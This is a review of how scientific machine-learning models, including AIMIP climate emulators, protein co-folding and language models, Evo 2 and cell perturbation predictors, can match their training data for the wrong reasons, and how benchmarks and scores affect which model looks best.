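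*ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) introduced ACE2-ERA5, an emulator that reproduces past warming. But ACE2.1-ERA5, the version retrained for AIMIP without carbon dioxide as an input, shows very little warming over land. Henn and colleagues think the missing input is the likely reason.

However, Baxter, Rucker and colleagues showed in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026) that the older model, ACE2-ERA5, reproduced the trend for the wrong reason. They ran it 37 times with observed sea temperatures and carbon dioxide, and 37 times with the same sea temperatures but carbon dioxide fixed at its average for the training years. With fixed carbon dioxide, the warming over land disappeared.

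Physics-based models, by contrast, warm the land by 0.90 °C from 1981 to 2014 when given observed sea temperatures. When modellers hold carbon dioxide and other outside influences at preindustrial levels, the land still warms by 0.60 °C, because a warmer ocean heats and moistens the air that moves over the continents. About two thirds of the land warming in these models therefore comes through the ocean, compared with almost none in ACE2-ERA5. The physics-based experiment also holds pollution and ozone fixed, unlike the ACE2-ERA5 experiment, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

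The newest version still has this fault. In *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*, McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) held carbon dioxide at its 1940 level and found that the emulator's global warming from 1980 to 2019 fell to roughly half the ERA5 trend, even though sea temperatures were unchanged. They call this a known failure of training only on ERA5. The emulator's response is more realistic in the stratosphere, which carbon dioxide cools. When carbon dioxide is fixed, the emulator no longer reproduces the observed cooling there.

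Short forecasts do not reveal whether a climate emulator responds wrongly to warming. *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators* (2026) reports that changing the carbon dioxide level barely affected a single six-hour forecast by ACE2-ERA5. In a long run of a related model, ACE2-SHiELD, holding carbon dioxide fixed removed about 86% of the 1995–2014 trend in the height of a mid-atmosphere pressure level, which rises as the air below it warms.

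A model that receives both sea temperature and carbon dioxide as inputs can wrongly attribute the ocean's effect to carbon dioxide. If carbon dioxide is left out, the model can instead attribute its effect to the ocean. If the physics-based models are right, an AIMIP model that exactly matched ERA5's historical land warming trend would be overestimating the ocean's influence by about half.

### What counts as sea temperature on land

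The 290 K constant mentioned earlier is one of several ways AIMIP developers dealt with the lack of a sea temperature on land.

| Model | What it receives on land | Does that value rise with the ocean in the warmer runs? | Land response to a 4 °C warmer ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM (two versions) | Learned land information in place of sea temperature | No value to raise | Warms more than the ocean |
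| DLESyM | Values interpolated from the sea to the east and west | Yes | Warms more than the ocean |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | A constant | No | Warms, but no more than the ocean |
| cBottle-1.3 | A constant 290 K | No | Cools |
| MD-1.5 | A constant, plus a marker for missing values | No | Cools |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | The land temperature it has predicted itself | No value to raise | Cools |

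Henn and colleagues suggest that these choices may explain some of the differences between the models, but not necessarily the overall pattern. The table supports this conclusion. Of the four models that use a constant, two cool the land and two warm it. ACE2.1-ERA5 and NeuralGCM both avoid filling in values, yet they respond in opposite ways. Something else must matter too, and Henn and colleagues point to the design of the networks and their sensitivity to large-scale changes in their inputs.

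The choice could still affect individual results. A map of land and sea makes DLESyM more likely to ignore its invented land values but doesn't guarantee that it will. Because those values rise as the ocean warms, the model's realistic land warming may come partly from its inputs. NeuralGCM gets no such help, so its result is stronger evidence of a sound response. Baxter and colleagues attribute that result to NeuralGCM's physical equations, which carry the ocean's warmth over the land.

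To measure the effect of the fill, a team would have to train the same model several times, changing only the fill. Singh, Brunstein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Skill and Stability of ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen under Multi-Decadal Climate Simulations*, did this for some related choices, such as whether the loss function counts errors in sea temperature at land points. But they judged the variants by their average climate in 2015–2024, so the comparison does not show which choices give the best response to a warmer ocean. Results also varied considerably between training runs that differed only in the random seed.

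With the ocean 4 °C warmer, ArchesWeatherGen warmed the air near the surface by less than the physics-based average of 4.48 °C, and its response by latitude to 2 °C of ocean warming was already close to its response to 4 °C. Singh and colleagues have another explanation for their own models' weak response, which is that the underlying network predicts the next day's atmosphere directly, and its predictions tend towards the average of the training data when its inputs are unfamiliar. Predicting the daily change instead might avoid this, but in the team's earlier experiments such models became unstable in long runs.

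Predicting changes may also have a weakness. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt points out in *AI and climate modeling update* (2026) that tomorrow's weather usually resembles today's, and that emulators learn this persistence from ERA5. If the ocean suddenly warms, an emulator may leave the atmosphere unchanged, whereas a physics-based model would warm it.

### Matching the record without the mechanism

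The AIMIP models simulate different amounts of warming even over a period covered by their training data. Between 1981 and 2014, the land warmed by 0.96 °C in ERA5. Baxter and colleagues found that 90% of the physics-based runs fell between 0.63 and 1.06 °C, while 90% of the AIMIP runs fell between −0.28 and 1.18 °C. The negative values come from MD-1.5, but without that model the range is still 0.26 to 1.24 °C.

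A model can miss a trend in its training data when its loss function measures errors over a few hours or days. A trend of 0.96 °C over 34 years is only about 0.00002 °C per six-hour step, so missing it barely increases the loss.

An emulator can also produce a realistic trend through unrealistic behaviour. In the ArchesWeather runs, land temperature jumps at some point between 1981 and 1994, and the timing varies from run to run. When Baxter and colleagues allowed for the jump, the ratio of the land trend to the ocean trend fell by 34%.

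Carbon dioxide and ozone loss have cooled the stratosphere in recent decades. Most AIMIP models reproduce this cooling, although their inputs include neither cause. They have probably learned to associate a cold stratosphere with a warm ocean because the two occurred together. ACE2.1-ERA5 has almost no stratospheric trend, as physics would suggest for a model without carbon dioxide or ozone changes, but this counts as an error when measured against ERA5.

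Baxter and colleagues found the strongest evidence of memorisation in the quasi-biennial oscillation, a roughly two-year cycle in which winds high above the equator switch between easterly and westerly. Only cBottle-1.3 reproduced it. From 1980 to 2014, its winds had a correlation of 0.98 with those in ERA5 in every run, but from 2015, when the training data ended, the correlation was −0.1.

The cycle arises within the atmosphere, so sea temperatures do not determine its timing. cBottle-1.3 would rank first in a test on the training years alone, but it generates each state of the atmosphere separately, using sea temperature and the date, so it cannot carry the cycle forward from one month to the next. Baxter and colleagues conclude that it matches the pattern of sea temperatures to a training year and retrieves the winds that went with it.

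The same model does not memorise everything. Its year-to-year changes in land temperature followed ERA5 slightly better after 2014 than before (a detrended correlation of 0.87, up from 0.78), although the land was 0.85 °C too cold on average. Sea temperature largely controls land temperature, so the relationship the model learned between them remained useful. Users therefore have to check each variable separately.

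More data of the same kind may not solve these problems. Falasca (2026), in *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, trained neural networks on very long records from a small mathematical system whose true behaviour was known. When the records included every variable, the emulator reproduced both the system's normal statistics and its response to a disturbance. When the records left out some variables, the emulator's success depended on which variables remained and how it represented the missing ones. Real climate emulators also leave out variables. Many of the AIMIP models, for example, do not explicitly predict clouds.

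### Repairs that use only the historical record

Variable masking is one attempt to make an emulator less dependent on any single input. At each training step, the program picks between 0 and 20 of the 44 inputs at random, replaces them with their long-term averages and marks them as missing. The emulator must still predict every output, including the masked variables, so it has to learn to predict the same output from different combinations of inputs.

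*Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* reports a test of this method under AIMIP's rules, without carbon dioxide as an input. Both the masked and the unmasked emulator received the global average surface temperature as a separate input and predicted other temperatures relative to it. In 2015–2024, the unmasked emulator underestimated the warming trend by 0.28 °C per decade and the masked one by 0.18 °C. Masking also reduced the typical error in annual global temperature from 0.40 to 0.27 °C, but the total water in the atmosphere drifted further from ERA5.

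The emulator now matches the record better, but it may still attribute the warming to the wrong cause. Its inputs do not include carbon dioxide, so it could have improved by overestimating the ocean's contribution. Runs with a warmer ocean would be a stronger test.

Another method, ReRoute, adapts the already trained ACE2-ERA5 for runs with fixed carbon dioxide, also using only historical data. *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that the adapted model produces tropical cyclone tracks closer to those in ERA5. The fixed-carbon-dioxide results cannot be checked directly against ERA5, because the real concentration kept rising.

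### Emulators trained on simulations

In a physics-based model, modellers can change the ocean and carbon dioxide separately, which provides evidence that the historical record lacks. Developers can train an emulator on these experiments and check it by running the same experiment in both models.

Training on simulations doesn't help if they only cover the historical climate. ACE2-SHiELD learned from runs of SHiELD, a physics-based model from NOAA, with observed sea temperatures and carbon dioxide. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, report that ACE2-SHiELD warmed by only about 0.3 °C between 1980 and 2020 when carbon dioxide was held at its 1979 level. With the ocean 4 °C warmer, it predicted that land would cool, as ACE2.1-ERA5 did.

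Clark and colleagues then ran nine five-year simulations with SHiELD under deliberately unnatural conditions. The ocean warmed by 1 °C a year, while carbon dioxide changed every 30 days to a random level between a quarter and four times a central value. The central value was the 1997 concentration in three runs, twice that in three others and four times that in the rest. The carbon dioxide level could therefore no longer be predicted from the sea temperature.

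They trained a new emulator on a mixture of these runs and more ordinary ones. With fixed carbon dioxide, it warmed as SHiELD did. With the ocean 4 °C warmer, its map of temperature changes had a typical error of only 0.22 °C. It needed 90 years of simulated data, compared with about 132 for ACE2-SHiELD.

The team also trained the same design without the random runs. That version did reasonably well near the surface with fixed carbon dioxide, but clearly worse when the ocean was 4 °C warmer. A mild test can therefore miss a fault that appears under stronger warming.

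When Clark and colleagues suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide, the lower atmosphere in SHiELD warmed gradually because the ocean takes time to heat up. The new emulator also reproduced this gradual warming, whereas an older emulator, ACE2-SOM, moved the lower atmosphere to its final, much warmer state in about 90 days.

In one of four 1,000-year runs, the new emulator suddenly shifted to a different climate in year 506, and the surface warmed by 1.6 °C in about eight years. The developers don't yet know why. The emulator also inherits SHiELD's errors. Baxter and colleagues note that the method can't currently be used for models trained on ERA5, because ERA5 contains only one climate history.

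Schmidt considers emulators successful for tasks such as tuning physics-based models, filling in scenarios between those already simulated and producing larger ensembles, largely because scientists can check an emulator's results against the model it emulates and decide how far to trust them. He also finds that the AIMIP models work well in the domain they were designed for but give mostly unreliable answers outside it.

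Some evidence supports this defence. In one standard experiment, modellers warm or cool one patch of ocean at a time and measure how the planet's energy balance changes, which takes 2,200 simulated years. *Applying the ACE2 Emulator to SST Green's Functions* (2025) reports that a version of ACE2 trained on the physics-based model E3SMv3 completed the experiment about 100 times faster than E3SMv3, with qualitatively similar results, although its training data included no such patches. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) reports that an ocean emulator also captured much of the response to unfamiliar forcing of the model it was trained on, within the range of its training data.

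Comparing an emulator with its parent model can also reveal faults that a comparison of averages would miss. *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (2026) found that the emulators matched the extremes but lost some of the tendency of summer conditions on land to persist. A second physics-based model with the same sea temperatures as the emulators showed no such loss, so differences in sea temperature could not explain it.

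Schmidt argues that no emulator is yet a real climate model, partly because emulators lack a climate sensitivity to carbon dioxide. That reason applies to the AIMIP models, which do not take carbon dioxide as an input, but not to the emulator built by Clark and colleagues. When coupled to a simple ocean, their emulator reproduced SHiELD's climate at three times the 1997 carbon dioxide concentration, a case that was not in its training data.

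### How natural variability changes the winner

A parent model does not supply a single correct answer either, because runs with slightly different starting conditions differ by chance, even over decades. Developers must decide how many runs to average before treating the result as the truth, and their choice can change which emulator scores best.

Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues examined this question in *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators* (2024). They started with ClimateBench, a popular test in which emulators turn a path of future emissions directly into maps of yearly temperature and rainfall. The test compares these maps with the average of three runs of a physics-based model for each emissions path. It covers the years 2080–2100 of a middle path, and the training data include both lower and higher paths, so emulators do not have to predict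 beyond the range they have seen.

As a baseline, they used linear pattern scaling, which needs only two straight-line formulas:

global temperature change = *a* × total carbon dioxide emitted + *b*

local change = *c* × global temperature change + *d*

Each grid cell has its own values of *c* and *d*. Earlier researchers had also tried this method on ClimateBench, but they gave it the true global temperatures from the test data. This made the comparison unfair, so later papers named deep-learning emulators as the best.

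Given the same inputs, the baseline mapped temperature, rainfall and heavy rainfall more accurately than ClimaX, a foundation model with 108 million parameters. Its normalised error for rainfall was 1.87, compared with 2.19 for ClimaX. ClimaX was more accurate only for the difference between day and night temperatures. The rainfall result was surprising because rainfall does not respond linearly to warming.

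Lütjens and colleagues suspected that chance variation was responsible. If runs vary independently, averaging *n* of them divides the chance variation by √*n*, so an average of three runs keeps 58% of a single run's variation and an average of 50 keeps 14%. A flexible neural network can fit some of what remains as if emissions had caused it, but a straight line is too rigid to do so.

To test this, they took another physics-based model with 50 runs per emissions path. They trained both a neural network and the linear baseline on averages of different numbers of runs, and scored them against the average of all 50. For rainfall, the baseline scored better when they trained on three runs, the two methods were about equal at six, and the network scored better with more. For temperature, the baseline scored better regardless of the number of runs. Some sets of three runs reversed the usual result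 for rainfall, so the ranking on ClimateBench may have depended partly on which three runs its developers had.

With all 50 runs, the network's rainfall error was 0.0748 mm per day, only about 5% lower than the baseline's 0.0785. The team also stopped training the network when its error on the test data stopped improving, which gave it some advantage over the baseline.

Most modelling centres produce only one to ten runs per emissions path. A developer with three runs has good reason to choose the linear method even for rainfall, unless they can run more simulations. Developers who train on ERA5 cannot reduce the chance variation by adding runs, because there is only one real climate history.

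## What do protein and genome models take for granted?

Most structure predictors give one main shape for each protein, and they work best when that shape resembles one in their training data. Protein language models score sequences higher when they come from the species that biologists have studied most. These biases come from the training data, without anyone having written them into the models, just as some AIMIP models have faults because they were trained on a single climate record. The genome model Evo 2 also has a gap in its training data, but its developers left that gap deliberately and announced it.

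### Solved structures as the truth

AlphaFold 3 and its successors learn mostly from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of structures solved in laboratories. Most entries come from X-ray crystallography, which works only if the protein forms crystals, or from cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen samples. The PDB is the field's main reference product because developers both train and test their models on it. Like ERA5, it is partly interpretation, because scientists fit a model of the atoms to their measurements.

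Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* that many entries fail even relaxed quality standards. This matters most for structures that include a ligand, a small molecule such as a drug, because the positions of single atoms are important there. Other entries show the ligand in one of two mirror-image forms, but their chemical description of it does not specify which. Models therefore learn from some inputs that do not match the structures they are trained to predict. This may help explain why 16% of the predictions in the team's tests had the wrong mirror-image form.

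The archive also reflects what laboratories chose to study. When Škrinjar and colleagues grouped recently released structures by similarity, the largest group was 171 structures of a single coronavirus enzyme with different small molecules. These choices now affect predictions for proteins whose structures no laboratory has solved, since Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offers more than 260 million predicted structures.

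### One shape for a moving protein

Many proteins work by changing shape. Haemoglobin, for example, shifts between a form that holds oxygen weakly and one that holds it strongly. Disordered proteins have no stable shape, so crystal structures contain little information about them. A standard predictor still outputs a position for every atom.

The predicted shape may be the wrong one for the user's purpose. Škrinjar and colleagues show a case in which AlphaFold 3 predicted a different shape from the laboratory structure, which was a kinase (a common type of drug target) in an inactive shape. *Assessing State-Specific Accuracy of Cofolding Models for Kinases and GPCRs* (Obendorf, Doering and colleagues) tested four models on kinases and on a family of cell-surface receptors. The models adapted the binding pocket to the ligand, but often got the protein's wider shape wrong. According to the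 reviewers of *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes*, models can place a ligand correctly even in a wrongly shaped protein, and they miss rare changes of shape. A chemist who wants a drug to bind only the inactive form of a kinase therefore can't rely on the ligand's predicted position alone.

Some developers now try to predict the whole range of shapes a molecule can take. Microsoft's BioEmu2 (Gastegger, Foster et al., 2026) lets the user choose between two modes. One imitates the static structures in the PDB, and the other samples the shapes a molecule would take at room temperature. The team tried both on adenylate kinase, an enzyme that closes around its ligands and then reopens. The first mode produced narrow clusters near the known open and closed shapes, while the second produced a continuous range. In both modes, the predicted shapes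 shifted when the team added the ligands.

The second mode needs a different reference product, because the PDB does not record how much time a protein spends in each shape. Gastegger and colleagues used molecular dynamics, a physics-based simulation of moving atoms. For proteins and protein complexes, BioEmu2 found about half of the states that the simulations visited. Its errors in free energy, which determines how common each state is, were 0.7 to 1.2 kilocalories per mole. At room temperature,

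error in a state's share = e^(free-energy error ÷ 0.6)

so an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole makes a state about five times too common or too rare. A shape that the protein takes 10% of the time could come out at 2% or 50%. BioEmu2 still did much better than Protenix v2 and the default version of Boltz-2, which did not learn from simulations. But its truth now depends on the approximate forces in the simulations, which are themselves a contestable choice.

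### What the confidence score measures

Structure predictors report how confident they are in each part of a prediction. The best-known score, pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100. Developers train the model to estimate how well the distances between atoms in its prediction will match those in an experimental structure. As Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) explain in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, a score above 70 generally means the protein's backbone is right, and a score above 90 means close agreement with experiment is very likely. Low scores are common in disordered regions, where they may reflect the protein's lack of a fixed structure rather than a failure of the model.

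A high pLDDT therefore predicts agreement with the kind of structure found in the PDB. It does not estimate how long the protein keeps that shape, whether it adopts others, or whether a ligand would bind.

To judge the predicted position of a ligand, users often rely on another score, ipTM, which rates the contact between two molecules. Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, tested it on seven models, with 25 predictions for each combination of protein and ligand. Choosing the prediction with the highest score gave a correct result 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for a random choice. Ranking could not help in about three quarters of cases, because the 25 predictions were either all correct or all wrong.

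The scores also mean different things in different models. Škrinjar and colleagues found that ipTM best separated right from wrong predictions at a threshold of 0.75 for Chai-1, 0.92 for AlphaFold 3, 0.95 for Boltz-1 and 0.99 for Protenix. A user who applies one model's threshold to another may accept many wrong structures or reject many good ones.

Repeating the prediction gives a better indication of whether it is correct. Broster and colleagues measured how closely the 25 predictions agreed with one another. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect prediction, this measure is higher for the correct one about 87% of the time, compared with 76% for ipTM and 50% for guessing. But even when all 25 predictions lay within 0.5 ångströms (0.05 nanometres) of one another, 7% of them were wrong on average.

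### Altered binding sites

A model can reach a correct answer by representing the forces between atoms or by recalling a similar case. *AlphaInterp* points out that this difference matters for every tool built on the model, because the tool inherits either a sound foundation or a dependence on past examples.

Masters and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by changing proteins and ligands so that they should no longer fit together. They tested four co-folding models, which predict a protein and its ligand together: AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. Their main case was CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Positively charged amino acids in the binding site hold the negatively charged ATP in place.

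The team replaced the 11 amino acids closest to ATP in three ways. Replacing them with glycine, the smallest amino acid, removed the side chains that hold ATP. Replacing them with phenylalanine, which is bulky, filled the site. In the third version, the team swapped each amino acid for one with very different properties. In other tests, they changed the ligand instead, by reversing the charge of ATP's tail or by attaching methyl groups to glucose, the ligand of another enzyme. They also ran physics-based simulations to estimate how often each ligand would stay in its site.

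| Change | Bound in the simulation | What the models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| CDK2 and ATP, unaltered | 61% | All four placed ATP correctly |
| Site emptied with glycine | 42% | All four kept ATP in much the same position |
| Site filled with phenylalanine | 0% | Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom left ATP entirely inside, and the others stayed close to the site |
| Site given dissimilar amino acids | 0% | All four kept ATP in the site |
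| ATP's tail made positive | 0% | Little change in any model |
| Glucose with one methyl group | 81% | Only Chai-1 moved the glucose out |
| Glucose with five methyl groups | 0% | Chai-1 moved it out, and the others left it in or near the site |

The simulations do not support every criticism of the models. ATP still bound fairly often after the glycine change, so keeping it in place was a defensible prediction. Chai-1's prediction changed with the first methyl group, as Masters and colleagues had expected, but the simulation suggests that it changed too early. The filled site and the reversed charge are much stronger evidence against the models, because the simulated ligand never stayed bound and some predictions had overlapping atoms.

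Three of the four models also kept a ligand in the altered site of MEK1, a structure that, unlike CDK2 with ATP, was not in the training data. The team then applied the three changes to 285 complexes and tested AlphaFold 3 on them. More than half of the ligands that AlphaFold 3 had originally placed correctly stayed where they were. Among complexes with a confidence score above 80, 42–52% kept the original position after a change, compared with 78% without one. AlphaFold 3 therefore responded to some of the changes, but a high score did not show which predictions to trust. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reports the same kind of insensitivity in predictions of the protein's own structure.

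Masters and colleagues offer a likely explanation. Co-folding models receive a list of related protein sequences and, often, related structures. Changing a few amino acids barely changes which relatives a search finds, so the model receives almost the same information. This choice of inputs is contestable, but it helped AlphaFold succeed, because sequences that evolved together contain clues about which parts of a protein touch.

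The test also requires the models to predict whether a ligand binds at all, which they were not built to do. The PDB entries used to train them to place ligands show ligands that did bind. A co-folding model learns where a ligand goes and must put it somewhere, even when the ligand would not bind.

### Sorting tests by similarity

Runs N' Poses, the benchmark by Škrinjar and colleagues, uses only real complexes and so avoids this problem. It contains 2,600 structures released after 30 September 2021, the training cut-off of the four main models it tested: AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1. A cut-off date alone does not make a structure new, because laboratories keep solving close relatives of known ones. The team therefore compared each test case with the whole training archive:

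similarity = share of the binding pocket that matches × overlap between the two ligands

If 80% of the pocket matches and the ligands overlap by 50%, the similarity is 40 out of 100. A prediction counts as correct if the ligand's atoms are typically within 2 ångströms of their true positions and its contacts with the protein are right.

All four models became less accurate as similarity fell. To check whether the unfamiliar cases were harder, the team gave the true protein shape to a physics-based docking program, which searches for the best fit. The program did about equally well at every level of similarity. The physics of the unfamiliar cases was therefore no harder, although a user would not normally have the true protein shape.

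The team's baseline simply took the most similar training complex and laid the new ligand over the old one. For familiar cases, it came quite close to AlphaFold 3 when only the ligand's position counted. The baseline had an advantage because the team used the true structure to choose which complex to copy. Even so, a high score on familiar cases is weak evidence that a model has learned physics.

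Ordinary tests consist mostly of familiar cases. In PoseBusters, a common benchmark, 87% of the complexes have a similarity above 50. AlphaFold 3's developers excluded close matches using limits on protein and ligand similarity, but Škrinjar and colleagues found that such limits miss many cases where a similar molecule sits in a similar pocket. Protenix's developers were the only ones among the four models' teams to list memorisation as an expected limitation.

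The benchmark measures how familiar the correct answer is, but does not show whether a wrong prediction is a copy of something in the training data. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) therefore proposes scoring each predicted pose by how closely it matches a training ligand in chemical features, shape and location.

The kind of similarity to training data that matters also depends on the task. In Runs N' Poses, the models usually got the pocket right but struggled with the ligand. *MIRAGE* (2026) examined predictions of how strongly a ligand binds and found that accuracy depended on whether the protein's family was familiar from training, while the ligand's similarity to training ligands made no significant difference. A leakage check based only on ligand similarity would miss the effect of protein family.

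### How developers have responded

Extending Boltz-2's training data to structures released up to June 2023 added more than 25,000 PDB entries. This made more of the test cases familiar, but Škrinjar and colleagues found no clear improvement on the unfamiliar ones. Boltz-1x, which pushes predictions towards physically possible arrangements, removed most of the overlapping atoms but did not change the overall pattern, since a physically possible position can still be wrong.

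Isomorphic Labs (2026), Google DeepMind's drug-discovery spin-off, acknowledged that AlphaFold 3 can struggle with structures unlike its training examples. It presented a successor, IsoDDE, that more than doubles the earlier model's accuracy on the least familiar cases in the Runs N' Poses benchmark. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’*, Mohammed AlQuraishi, who is developing open versions of AlphaFold, called this a major advance but added that "we know nothing of the details".

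Isomorphic has no plans to reveal its method, so outsiders cannot tell whether the gain comes from a better design or from more data. Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals noted that Isomorphic had sought access to drug companies' private structures. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential, because his team is still making gains with public data. Whether Isomorphic used private data affects how to interpret the benchmark, since a structure missing from the PDB before the cut-off may closely resemble one in a private collection.

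Open models have made less progress on these cases. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) tested four models on 90 ligands with a similarity below 20. AlphaFold 3 was right for 28.9% and ESMFold2, released in 2026, for 27.8%, a difference of one ligand. An add-on method, SoupFold, raised the score of another model, OpenDDE, from 15.6% to 24.4%. With so few ligands, chance could move a score of 29% by about nine points either way. The shortage will be hard to fix because only 76 of the 2,073 systems in Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, a public version of the benchmark, fall in this group.

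Other developers have changed the training data. Genesis Molecular AI trained its model, Pearl, partly on artificial structures based on physics, but Walters noted in *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For* that the company had not disclosed the source of these structures. The company's *Zero-shot Pearl System Surpasses All Cofolding Models on OpenBind* (2026) reports the best results on a new set of 802 complexes. All of them involve the same viral enzyme, so the test covers many ligands but provides little evidence of how Pearl performs on unfamiliar proteins.

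In November 2026, the start-up SimpleX released Tetra-1, which combines text and protein structure in one model. Jiqizhixin's *语言模型推理折叠蛋白质？* (2026) reports that Tetra-1 beat both AlphaFold 3 and IsoDDE in public tests on new structures, and that users can ask in ordinary language for the shape linked to a particular function. That would address the single-shape problem, because users could choose which shape to predict.

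A blind contest held every two years offers an independent check, since entrants do not have the experimental answers. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places in the latest round by running several predictors and selecting among their results. Blind tests prevent a model from training on the answer, but it can still train on similar structures. Škrinjar and colleagues found it hard to judge deep-learning methods from the previous round because there were few protein–ligand targets and the PDB already held very similar structures.

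### Species that count for more

Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences, which are far more plentiful than solved structures. They can give any sequence a likelihood, which measures how typical it is of the training data. Protein designers often use this likelihood as a stand-in for fitness, meaning how well the protein performs its function.

Ding and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling* that the likelihoods these models assign are systematically higher for some species, whatever the protein. The main cause is that popular databases contain many more sequences from some species than from others. According to Valence Labs' summary of the study, species explained 26% to 69% of the variation in likelihood for the same type of protein, depending on the model.

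Suppose, as a simplification, that a protein's score is its quality plus a bonus for resembling proteins from well-sampled species. A heat-tolerant enzyme from a rarely studied microbe has a quality of 5 and no bonus, so it scores 5. A variant that more closely resembles a protein from the laboratory bacterium *E. coli* has a quality of 4 and a bonus of 2, so it scores 6. A design program that maximises the score will choose the worse enzyme. The bias may matter little to someone designing proteins for humans, mice or *E. coli*, but it can steer designs away from the unusual adaptations of organisms that live in extreme conditions.

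This imbalance arose without a sampling plan, as researchers added whatever they had studied to public protein databases (Arcadia Science, 2024). Databases of human DNA have a similar imbalance between ancestries. Developers could give every species equal weight, but the model would then rely more on species with few sequences, where a single error has more effect. Which weighting is better depends on what the model is for.

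Training sets have since grown much larger. ESMC, which Biohub (2026) released in May, was trained on about 2.8 billion sequences. But *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) warns that more data will solve only some of the problems with biological databases, and lists over-represented families and species among the difficulties. If new sequences come from the same organisms, the larger database will keep the old proportions.

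*Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) examined how ESM models handle viral proteins, which are scarce in their training data. The models generally reconstructed viral proteins less well than proteins from cells. Larger models narrowed the gap, but more for some virus families than for others. Even where the likelihoods were poor, the models' internal representations contained information specific to viruses, so a tool trained on those representations might work better than one that uses the likelihood directly.

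### The viruses left out of Evo 2

Evo 2 learned from over 128,000 whole genomes and other genetic data, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*. Its developers deliberately left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi. Their stated reason was to reduce the risk of misuse, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*.

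This is a value choice, because the developers accepted worse predictions for what they judged to be greater safety. The weaker predictions on human viruses also affect people with good reasons to study them, such as vaccine researchers who want to know which mutations matter. Users need to know exactly which viruses are affected. Progress Educational Trust mentions only viruses that infect humans, whereas Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* also includes those that infect animals and plants. A plant scientist who read only the first account might trust the model's predictions about a crop virus.

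Other developers have chosen to include dangerous viruses. The AlphaFold database has a section of predicted structures from human and animal viruses with pandemic potential, meant to support work on vaccines and antiviral drugs. This choice is compatible with leaving such viruses out of a model that can write genomes, because a predicted protein structure carries different risks. But it shows that leaving them out is not the only responsible policy.

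Another objection is that the exclusion protects too little. The Gavi article discusses an experiment in which researchers used Evo 2 and another model to design viruses that infect bacteria. It supports such research, because these viruses might treat antibiotic-resistant infections, but questions whether safeguards are developing fast enough. One developer's decision also does not bind any other. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a proposal to govern some high-risk biological data the way health records are governed. Under such a system, developers alone would no longer decide what a model may learn from.

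## Does the choice of score decide which model of a cell is best?

The choice of score often decides which model is best, because the leading models perform similarly and the scores measure different things. Cell models predict how a cell's gene activity changes when a scientist switches off a gene or adds a drug. In August 2025, a team including researchers in Heidelberg reported that none of seven deep-learning models predicted these changes better than very simple formulas. Other researchers argue that this result is largely due to the scores used. In a June 2026 study of drug responses, one model fell from first place to fifth out of six when the score changed.

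### The task

A gene's activity, or expression, is the amount of RNA a cell makes from it. Laboratories often use Perturb-seq to study what a gene does. They turn the gene down, off or up with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, then count the RNA molecules from every gene in thousands of single cells. The method detects only a small part of each cell's RNA, so typically more than 90% of the counts are zero. Researchers therefore usually average the counts across all the cells that received the same change, or perturbation.

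The model receives data on untreated cells, known as controls, along with either the name of the perturbed gene or the structure of the drug molecule. It must predict the average expression of every gene after the perturbation. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and their effects differ between cell types, so laboratories can test only a small fraction of the combinations of gene and cell type.

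### Simple formulas that did as well

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep-learning models. They began with an experiment in which researchers had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in leukaemia cells. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and had to predict the other 62 pairs. The main baseline simply added up the effects of the two genes:

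prediction for A and B together = profile with A + profile with B − control profile

This formula uses no data on pairs, yet its errors were substantially smaller than those of all seven models. The formula can't predict an interaction, where two genes together do more or less than the sum of their separate effects. The deep-learning models can in principle predict interactions, but they were no better at finding them than a baseline that assumed the pair had no effect.

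The team then tested predictions for single genes that were absent from the training data. The simplest baseline predicts the mean of all perturbations in the training data for every gene. None of the deep-learning models consistently beat it. The most accurate method was a linear model that used perturbation data from a different cell line. Pretraining on large collections of unperturbed cells helped much less.

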